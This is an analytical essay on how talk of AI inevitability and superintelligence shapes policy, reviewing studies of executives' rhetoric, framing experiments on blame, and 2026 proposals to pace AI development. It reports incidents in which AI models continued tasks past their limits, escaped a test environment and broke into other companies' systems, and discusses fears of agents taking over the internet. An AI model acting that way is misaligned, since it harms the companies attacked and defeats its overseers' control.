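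Becker likes to show audiences a clip in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says once a really powerful superintelligence exists, "addressing climate change will not be particularly difficult". Horgan replies that the data centers needed to build it are adding to the problem now. The charge of hiding responsibility is strong here, because Altman offers a future machine as the answer to a problem that governments and companies, including his own, could work on today. Horgan is less reliable on science. He says there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008, but drugs that remove natural limits on the immune response arrived in 2011 and have given some patients with advanced melanoma many more years.

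James O'Sullivan points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the industry's "prophets" present God-like superintelligence as inevitable, yet present themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Together, these claims help a company that wants to go on building, because the first excuses the work and the second makes the company seem indispensable. But the company's motive for saying that AI will be powerful has no bearing on whether it will be.

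### Machines that act

Much of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "AI", which can mean a particular system that somebody has switched on or the whole effort to develop such systems. A particular system can be an agent in the modest sense that it has a goal, chooses steps toward it and tries another route when one fails. None of this requires consciousness. The whole effort has no goal of its own, because the people involved want different things.

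Machines already act in this sense. Anthropic's models did so when they broke into real systems during security tests disclosed in 2026. A setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and they continued the task despite evidence that they were not in a simulation.

The models, not the testers, broke into those systems, and it would be meaningless to say that technology did. Leo Marx advised writers not to make technology the subject of an active verb, but applying that rule to individual models would leave out one of the causes of the break-ins. People were still responsible, because they trained the models, set the task, made the mistake in the setup and decided to run the tests. In Aristotle's terms, each model was a mover that something else had moved.

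Winner's discussion of the word "autonomous" helps clarify this. For the philosopher Immanuel Kant, an autonomous will follows laws it gives itself. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can work for a long time without supervision. The models in these incidents were autonomous in the engineers' sense but not in Kant's, because somebody else gave them their task. Winner also quotes the economist Seymour Melman, who disliked talk of people in the grip of their weapons: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman is still right about whom to hold responsible, since a court cannot fine a model. But his statement is out of date as an account of causes, because no person intended what the models did.

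Individual AI systems that act also weaken the premise that only people change technology. Davis wrote in 2021 that technologies "are made exclusively by human activity". That was nearly true then. It is less true now that AI systems write code and find better ways to train their successors, and it will be false if they one day do all the research.

Kurzweil's remark about technology taking control of its own progression can be read as a forecast that companies will hand the design of AI over to AI and later be unable or unwilling to take it back. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is a forecast of the same kind. Critics can't refute either forecast by pointing out that people have always made technology, because both men expect that to change. They can still ask who would hand over the work and who could stop the handover. At least at first, the machines would depend on chips, electricity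 and buildings that people supply.

### Which claims fail and which survive

The next table applies the check of putting people back into the sentence to five claims from the forecasts.

| Claim | The same claim with people in it | Does the objection defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| The singularity is our destiny | None | Yes |
| AI will advance whatever people decide | Nobody will manage to stop the developers who want to continue | Yes, as first worded |
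| Computing will keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate | Chipmakers will keep cutting its cost if customers keep paying | No |
| AI will match human experts by 2029 | Companies will build such AI by 2029 if investors pay for it and governments allow it | No |
| AI will take over AI research | Companies will give the research to AI and let it continue | No |

The claim that the singularity is inevitable changes the most when people's decisions are included. It becomes a prediction about politics, and evidence about rivalry, treaties and the number of companies could make it more or less likely. It may be true, but a chart of computing prices can't establish it.

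The other three surviving claims may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to first movers, such as diminishing returns. Each now includes a condition that somebody could decide not to meet. This matters most when the forecaster runs an AI company, because "AI will match human experts by 2029" is then partly a statement of what the company intends to do.

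## Studies of how people talk about AI and what the wording does

The first-mover objection rests partly on two testable claims: that influential people describe AI as inevitable or self-moving, and that this wording changes what listeners think. Researchers have studied the first mostly by reading a few texts closely, and the second by running experiments.

### Inevitability in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Over about 15 hours, 21 people testified, many of them from the technology industry. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators repeated: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies that build it are advancing American values.

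Her clearest example of inevitability comes from William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach argues that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to this conclusion. If the senators got this belief from the industry, they did not get it from Dally's testimony. Dally testified only at the third hearing, after Booker had spoken of the genie at the first and Blumenthal had dismissed a pause at the second. Leach also finds the belief in Sam Altman's testimony at the first hearing, although she acknowledges that he never states it.

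Blumenthal doubted that companies would pause, because he thought AI had become a gold rush, with everybody after the gold and few law enforcers around. Prospectors act for themselves, so the comparison does not treat AI as a first mover. It is the same argument from competition that Vinge and Dafoe make. Blumenthal was right that companies would not pause. He still thought Congress could act, and later in 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a license.

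A remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell comes much closer to Aristotle's first mover, which causes motion by being desired. Russell estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called this "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Yet he had signed the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months, so a speaker's imagery doesn't reliably show whether they think people can stop.

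Leach's stronger point is that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but also warned that strict regulation would hold it back. The witnesses could answer that somebody will build AI anyway and that regulation affects only whether Americans build it first, and Dally did speak of preserving the American lead. That answer makes their position consistent but turns it into a claim about rival countries, and Congress could respond by seeking a treaty.

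Leach chose and sorted the passages herself and doesn't count how often witnesses called AI inevitable or said the opposite. Her study is good evidence that powerful people made the claim to lawmakers, but it can't show how common the claim was.

### Essays by AI executives

For *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), Pérez-Urbina listed 19 executives and investors with great influence over AI and chose the seven who had written most about its effects on society. He took two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025, and labeled sentences that expressed or contradicted an excessive trust in technology. Ten of the 14 texts both promised a nearly utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress.

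The second label covers any sentence that presents technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress. These are different claims. A doctor can think vaccines were essential to ending smallpox and still know that governments had to pay for them. The count therefore doesn't show how many of the texts called AI inevitable.

In 13 of the texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a solution, often a technical one. The exception was a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, which acknowledged no risks. Pérez-Urbina considers this pattern insidious because it makes technical fixes seem natural. His criticism is fair if the author never considers laws or not building something, but most useful writing on policy also names a problem and then proposes a solution.

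Pérez-Urbina scores each text by adding up the supportive sentences per thousand words, with more weight for the claims he considers central, and subtracting the critical ones. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, which he links to the excitement and competition that followed ChatGPT. With only two texts per author, this is weak evidence of a trend. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of the seven would rise 23 percent of the time. The scoring is also debatable, because acknowledging a risk counts as criticism when authors do it in their own voice, but acknowledging somebody else's concern counts as support for the doctrine.

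Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines only two essays, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both published in the autumn of 2024. He argues that both men say they are not prophets and then prophesy, and that both present AGI as the next step in history. In his reading, the risks they mention don't affect their conclusions, and they make their companies seem indispensable while hardly naming them.

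Altman writes that "Technology brought us from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age". Technology is the subject of the sentence, and people appear only as its object, "us". A historian would more likely write that people began to sow grain and keep animals. Altman also writes that the path to an "Intelligence Age" is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He doesn't say who paves it, and he lists human will as a material alongside compute and energy.

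He sums up the recent history of AI in the words "deep learning worked". Barkett calls this a passive construction. The verb is actually active, but Barkett is right about the effect, because the sentence leaves out the researchers who bet on deep learning and the investors who paid for it. A version that includes them would be "researchers at a few companies and universities made deep learning work, using a lot of investors' money".

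Elsewhere, Altman makes people the subject when he writes that after thousands of years "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips. His "we" is as vague as the one in Kurzweil's "We created that".

The two studies disagree about Amodei's essay. Barkett thinks it presents AGI as historically inevitable, while Pérez-Urbina cites it as an example of a milder optimism that directly contradicts the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. Both could be right, since AGI might be certain to arrive without being certain to do any good. But Barkett's main evidence is a passage about humanity's progress toward democracy, not the arrival of AGI, and Amodei declines to call even that progress inevitable: "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

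Each study relies on one reader, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have chosen the same labels. The readers also tend to share the critics' views. Pérez-Urbina describes his paper as written against the doctrine it studies. A reader who sympathized with the executives might well have labeled some sentences differently, though Pérez-Urbina reports many counterexamples and his position doesn't make his results wrong.

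### Determinism among the critics

Barkett reasons that if two competing companies tell the same story, the story probably comes from their position in the industry and not just from their leaders' personalities. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, give some reason to doubt this, because they find determinism in people with no AI to sell. They compared three texts: Andreessen's manifesto, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does now. They judge all three deterministic because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy.

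The word "unless" weakens the case for calling these forecasts fatalistic. A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient unless somebody treats it is not a fatalist. MIRI and DAIR are also making conditional forecasts. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, which would be pointless if nobody could use it, and DAIR says communities may refuse harmful technology. The label fits Andreessen better, because he expects markets and technology to bring prosperity almost automatically, but even he treats regulators as a serious obstacle.

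Larger samples give a more mixed picture. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, 57 in all, with a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the three main debates they identify is whether to slow AI development or speed it up, and people who argue about this presumably think that its pace can be chosen.

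### Who gets the blame

Critics worry that human-like descriptions of AI protect the people behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such risks, warns that companies might evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Experiments only partly support this worry.

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500 and announced that it was "not the product of a human mind". The French art collective behind it had used other people's algorithms and, it seems, a young programmer's code, but kept all the money. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments prompted by the sale. In the first, people who saw the AI as more human-like also held it more responsible for the art. This was only a correlation, so the second experiment varied how the AI was described.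 Some participants read about an AI tool that an artist used, and others read about an AI artist that acted on its own.

Participants who read about the AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The published statistics imply at least 320 participants and effects of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At 0.4, a randomly chosen reader of the AI-artist version would give the human artist less responsibility than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 61 percent of the time. The effects were larger when participants divided up awards or fines. The artist's share was roughly 0.6 standard deviations lower, and the technologist's was roughly 0.5 higher.

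The human-like description moved responsibility from the person who used the AI to the person who built it. This counts against critics' expectation that such language protects AI developers. However, the two versions differed in more than wording. An artist whose AI acts on its own has done less of the work, and readers may have been responding to that. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the AI's behavior in the story from the effect of the human-like language.

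Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tried to change only the grammar. For example, changing "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI" to "Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors to identify early-stage cancer" seems to shift credit from the doctors to the AI, although the events are the same. In their experiment, students read about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which one person died. One version made the chatbot the subject of active verbs, and the other presented it as a company's tool. The table gives the average responsibility ratings, on a scale up to 100, from the 122 students who finished the study and remembered the story.

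| Who was responsible | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages barely differ, and the company's rating is slightly higher when the AI is the grammatical agent, which is the opposite of what Petersen and Almor predicted. They argue that the averages are misleading because many ratings clustered at 0, 50 or 100. They found effects when they used a model suited to such data and accounted for each student's experience with AI. Students with little experience blamed the AI more when it was the agent. That wording also reduced blame for the company, but mainly among students with more experience. The researchers had expected wording to matter more to beginners.

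These effects are barely statistically significant and come from a small group of students at one university. The versions also differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version includes the statement that the chatbot "made an error", which may itself lead readers to blame the chatbot.

Blaming an AI matters most when someone has to pay for the harm. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divide the fault for an accident or loss, then divide it again without the AI as an option. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the company takes on the AI's share, its own share rises to 55 percent. If jurors instead increase all the remaining shares in proportion, the company's share rises to only 47 percent and the victim's rises to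 12, so the victim bears some of the blame first placed on the AI.

### Experiments on inevitability

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing the views of people who read that advanced AI is inevitable with those of people who read that it depends on human choices. This is a large gap, because critics of inevitability claims assume that such wording makes people give up.

The closest evidence concerns feelings of control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports that 45.4 percent of participants felt a lack of control when they read about human officials doing government work, compared with 81.6 percent of those who read a scenario about dependence on AI. However, the scenarios described different situations, not the same situation in different words.

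In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), participants who read about deceptive uses of AI were more likely to report a loss of personal control, but they became more willing to stop AI development altogether. Feeling less in control therefore does not necessarily make people passive. A claim that AI development is inevitable might have a different effect, since it implies that stopping is impossible, whereas a story about deception gives people a reason to try.

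*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) is more relevant to fatalism. It reports experiments, with samples of about 100 to 300 people, on how people choose when an AI is predicting their choice, and its title states the conclusion. But a prediction about a person's own next choice differs greatly from a forecast about an industry, so the result is at best suggestive about the effects of such forecasts.

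### Telling people that AGI is near

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults to test whether earlier predicted dates for AI change people's views. Participants read that experts expected "transformative AI" by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or were given no date. According to UC Merced's summary of the experiment, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about automation or more supportive of policies to help workers who lose their jobs. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, mentions slightly more anxiety but no meaningful change in support for retraining or a basic income.

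The participants' own estimates of when jobs would disappear hardly changed either. The experiment therefore shows that a date from experts does not persuade people much. It can't show what people would want from government if they believed the date was close.

An early date may not have surprised some Americans. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), American adults in 2023 typically expected the first AGI in two years but the first "human-level AI" in five. As in the surveys of AI researchers, the wording of the question alone may change a forecast by years. Swedes were far more skeptical. Most of the 1,026 people surveyed for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) did not expect AGI ever to arrive, and only 12 percent expected it within ten years. An experiment that gives participants an early date might have a larger effect in Sweden, where the date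 would surprise more people.

A predicted date may also be too abstract to change anyone's attitudes. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI tool helped participants imagine how a distant policy risk, unrelated to AI, could affect them personally. The tool shifted attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations more than an ordinary written scenario did, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16 more. One likely reason is that people had firmer opinions about science funding. If so, forecasts about AI will probably have less effect as people's opinions about AI become firmer.

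Short readings about AI risk did not significantly change specialists' beliefs either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with various statements before and after such a reading. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test of how people in the industry are affected by a story they hear for years.

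### Support for regulation

Support for regulating AI is already high, so wording has limited room to increase it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found broad support in seven countries, especially among people who consider AI a high risk. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll by the Future of Life Institute, found that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation. The institute campaigns for such regulation, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of questions, but the result fits the academic survey.

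Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed messages about AI's environmental effects to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. This is relevant to Altman's claims about climate change, but it shows the effect of promising benefits rather than of calling AI inevitable. Changing a label alone may have very little effect. In an earlier American survey, reported in GovAI's *Appendix C*, using "AI", "robots" or both made no difference to people's answers about whether the technology needs careful management.

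All these experiments measure what people say soon after reading something. Few of them check whether the effect lasts even a week. A participant who favors regulation on a questionnaire does not have to vote for it, pay for it or give up a useful product. The participants were mostly students, online workers and members of the public. Blumenthal's doubts about a pause mattered because he chaired a Senate subcommittee, and no experiment has tested whether different testimony would have changed a senator's mind.

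## How the rhetoric shapes talk of AI timelines

"AGI will arrive in 2029" sounds like a fact about the world, like the date of an eclipse. "Companies will build AGI by 2029 if investment continues and no government intervenes" is a conditional forecast. It includes the human choices it assumes, so investors and governments can see what they could change.

Forecasters often have conditions in mind but don't state them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he expects "superintelligence by 2030". His listeners presumably understand that a world war would change the date, but they may be less likely to think of a law or a treaty.

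### What a single probability leaves out

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2029 a 60 percent chance if governments do not impose a pause and a 20 percent chance if they do, and thinks a pause is 25 percent likely. (All these numbers are invented.) The overall chance is then

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 45% + 5% = 50%

If the forecaster publishes only the 50 percent, a legislator deciding whether to support a pause can't tell that the forecaster expects one to cut the chance from 60 percent to 20. Another forecaster could publish the same 50 percent while thinking a pause would make no difference.

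The overall figure can also change while the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same. If a pause becomes 50 percent likely, for example, the chance of AGI by 2029 falls to 40 percent. Newspapers might well report that drop as experts becoming more skeptical about AI.

Forecasts of AGI can also change the outcome, because governments read them. Suppose the chance of AGI is 60 percent without a pause and 20 percent with one, and the chance of a pause is always half the published chance of AGI. If the forecaster publishes 60 percent, a pause becomes 30 percent likely and the chance of AGI drops to 48 percent, so the forecast becomes wrong once people believe it. Only a forecast of 50 percent stays right after publication. Real governments don't follow a formula, but anyone who forecasts the actions of people who read forecasts has some version of this problem, unlike an astronomer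 predicting an eclipse.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check than Kurzweil's unconditional dates. If governments do pause, nobody will find out whether 60 percent was a good estimate for a world without a pause. Vague conditions make checking even harder, because "if investment continues" could excuse almost any miss unless the forecaster says how much investment.

### Dates that attract money

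Jedlička applies the concept of a self-fulfilling prophecy to AI. The sociologist Robert Merton's standard example is a bank run, in which customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

O'Sullivan argues that forecasts of AGI work in a similar way. Investors put money in because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies where they think the future is being built, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own industry. This leaves other kinds of AI research short of money and people. He also thinks the usual forecast of five to 20 years suits the companies because it is near enough to justify huge investments now but too far off for anyone to hold them to account.

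Moore's law is probably the clearest case of a technology forecast that helped to fulfill itself. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps that set targets for future chips, and each firm tried to be ready when it expected the others to be. Part of the smooth curve that Kurzweil extrapolates therefore comes from people who knew about it and worked to stay on it.

For AGI the argument is plausible, but the evidence is thinner. O'Sullivan says belief in AGI explains why Microsoft would invest $13 billion in OpenAI. But Microsoft also had an ordinary business reason, because it got models that it built into many of its commercial products. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the head of Anthropic, is a better sign that dates affect spending. One of its topics is whether the company is buying too little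 computing power "given their timelines". A company that expects AI to match a country of geniuses within a few years should presumably be ordering chips today. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the industry's spending depends on such expectations.

The comparison with a bank run is also limited, because withdrawals alone can make a bank fail, whereas money and talent produce AGI only if the methods work. Confident forecasts in the 1960s did not produce thinking machines by the 1980s. In the 1970s the British government cut funding for AI research after the mathematician James Lighthill reported that the field had not delivered what it promised. A bold prediction can attract funding, but it can also contribute to later cuts if the date passes without the promised result.

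### The pressure to build first

Vinge argued that competition would make the singularity inevitable. Fisher and Severini add that believing it is inevitable increases the competition. Companies and governments that think AGI is certain to come will do almost anything to get it first. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They hope that doubt about this would give governments and companies room to decide what they want.

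Doubt about AGI might not reduce the pressure to race much, because a company can have reason to race without being certain that AGI is achievable. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a company can spend an extra $20 billion to raise its chance of being first by ten percentage points, and that being first is worth $1 trillion. If the company gives AGI a 5 percent chance of being achievable, the extra spending is worth 0.05 × 0.10 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so the company should not spend the money. At 60 percent, the spending is worth $60 billion, so it should. A careful forecaster who calls AGI probable may therefore create nearly as much pressure as one who calls it certain.

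Belief in inevitability also lets a company excuse building a dangerous machine, since it can tell itself that somebody else would build it anyway and that holding back would achieve nothing. Amodei (2026) makes a partly similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where one of his reasons for rejecting a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

A false belief about rivals can start a race. Many physicists worked on the American atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

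Employees of the leading AI companies describe this kind of pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down.

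The employees are well placed to know that the pressure exists. It is harder to say how much of it comes from beliefs about AGI, because companies that sell competing products would race each other anyway.

### Short dates and the demand for limits

People who think AGI is near may also try to slow it down. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by expecting the technological singularity, which could happen even if the technological singularity never does. He lists early signs of resistance, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on AI. Predictions have mobilized people before, as when Marx's forecast of class conflict gave his followers a program and his opponents something to organize against.

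In 2026, many of the people asking for limits on AI were also building it. Axios reports that in June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI and disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

The employees published their letter a week later. According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, it had 1,134 signatures at first and later 1,386, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Their argument starts from a timeline, writing that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research,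 but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. This is a good reason, because a company that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know that they would too, and it can only guess until someone says so in public.

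In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress and explained why Amodei had changed his mind. He thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and trying would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

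Amodei's essay is the best evidence here that a short timeline can lead someone to ask for limits, because he gives it as one of his reasons for doing so. But his other reason is OpenAI's hacking incident, and the employees' letter also came soon after that incident. Forecasters had published short timelines for years without getting this response, so seeing a machine misbehave may have mattered more than the predicted dates.

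### What six weeks buys

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and is meant mainly to improve security and alignment. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

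The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", disagrees about what delaying the training run achieves. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is probably because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

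The group also estimated the effect of having companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period for each new model | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
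| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Repeated delays have a larger effect than one late training run because they hold up the process by which each model speeds up work on the next.

A legislator can use these forecasts to see how much a particular decision would change the date, which a bare "2029" doesn't show. The numbers are shaky. They are medians of very wide distributions, and the estimate for 60 to 90 days rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The group also wants a full pause as soon as possible, which gives it some reason to find smaller measures inadequate. Still, anyone who thinks six weeks would gain much more time can now dispute a specific model.

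Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about politics. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary.

### Altman on the eve of the singularity

Sam Altman said on a podcast released on December 6 that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He was agreeing with "the SF crowd", presumably people in San Francisco's AI industry. He expected the next generation of models to invent things that were previously impossible, perhaps even space elevators. He said the order of the inventions was unpredictable, "but the trend seems certain at this point".

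Four months earlier, ABC7's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) had reported that the singularity was already here. The two reports may not conflict, since ABC7 uses the word for a threshold at which AI can improve itself, and Stanciuc uses it for a point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow. But the word isn't much use in a forecast if the singularity can be both present and imminent. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the singularity has no agreed threshold and that Altman gave no date. Altman's statement is too vague to grade by the standards applied to Kurzweil's predictions.

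Altman called for limits more clearly. In full recursive self-improvement, AI builds better versions of itself without human help. Altman was not very confident that "we push the button" on this and "nothing goes wrong for people", so he wanted common limits on how fast and how far AI may go. He said the limits need not last forever because he thinks people will get smarter too, which is close to Kurzweil's view.

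### Whether these speakers treat AI as self-moving

Fisher and Severini quote Altman's 2021 description of the coming future as "unstoppable". By late 2026 he was talking about it differently. The phrase "we push the button" implies that people start the process and could decide not to. On November 30 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that "we must make deliberate choices" about the world they want to build. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a stronger line from the same post, in which they say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. They think every leading company should make that commitment. If every company did, superintelligence might never arrive, so they can't think it will arrive whatever people decide.

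Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, responds sarcastically: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The criticism is fair, because Altman runs one of the largest AI companies and could slow it down without waiting for an agreement, as Anthropic had just done on a small scale. He could answer that a company that stops alone loses its place to a less careful one, but he would then be blaming rivals, not AI, for the speed.

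Amodei's wording also varies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that "AI is advancing at a lightning pace", without mentioning people. In his November essay, he writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, compares an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, which sounds like a process nobody controls. He then says that people must coordinate to slow the race.

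So these speakers mostly don't treat AI as a first mover. They think competition drives it, and their inevitability claims, where they make any, are about politics. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a pause is undesirable is a question about what people ought to do. "Infeasible" is a prediction that they could not do it even if they wanted to. *Building Political Superintelligence* contains a blunter version, that "literally everyone knows" an international pause will never happen. (Lifland, for one, does not know this.)

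Merton's bank run fits these political predictions better than technology forecasts. A treaty works only if enough governments expect the others to keep it. If influential people keep saying that nobody will ever agree to a pause, governments have less reason to try, and the prediction may come true for that reason alone. In the invented example above, the chance of a pause would fall from 25 percent to zero, and the chance of AGI by 2029 would rise from 50 to 60 percent without any technical progress.

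### Whether talk of superintelligence is a distraction

Some critics think this debate is about the wrong subject. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, made this case, and O'Sullivan made it more fully in December 2025. While governments discuss machines that don't exist, he argues, algorithms already direct warehouse workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. Badly paid workers, many in poor countries, look at images of violence and abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them out. Police use software to choose which neighborhoods to patrol. None of this requires AGI, and governments could regulate it now.

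He also argues that this talk benefits the companies. If a company may be building humanity's last invention, investors worry less about its losses, and ordinary regulation looks trivial. Investors keep the profits if the breakthroughs come, but he expects the public to be left with much of the cost of the data centers if they don't.

O'Sullivan's evidence that governments neglect present harms is mixed. One of his examples is an American executive order that set its strictest requirements for the largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost 11 months before the essay appeared. He acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms as well as the risks of the most powerful models, so lawmakers can evidently work on both, although their time is limited.

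Reading about AI catastrophe doesn't seem to make the public care less about AI's present harms. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about catastrophic risks from AI to participants drawn from a sample of more than 10,000 Americans and Britons. Those who read the headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. The experiments are good evidence about the public, but they don't show how legislators divide their time or how foundations divide their grants.

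The main reply to the critics is that ignoring a likely event is also a choice. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments may need to slow AI down, and that by then it will be too late to start preparing. Building tools for slowing AI that are never used would waste some work, but needing them and not having them could cause enormous harm. This argument requires the event to be reasonably likely, since nobody can prepare for everything, but it doesn't depend on a particular date.

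The line between present and future harms has also become less clear. O'Sullivan called alignment a problem about "imaginary future minds". Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into companies, a present harm of the kind that people worried about superintelligence had predicted.

His suspicion about motives applies to calls for a slowdown as well as to hype. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leaders ahead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", which is not surprising, since Amodei also wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while maintaining export controls against it. The companies may be right about the danger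 and still propose rules that suit them, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rules.
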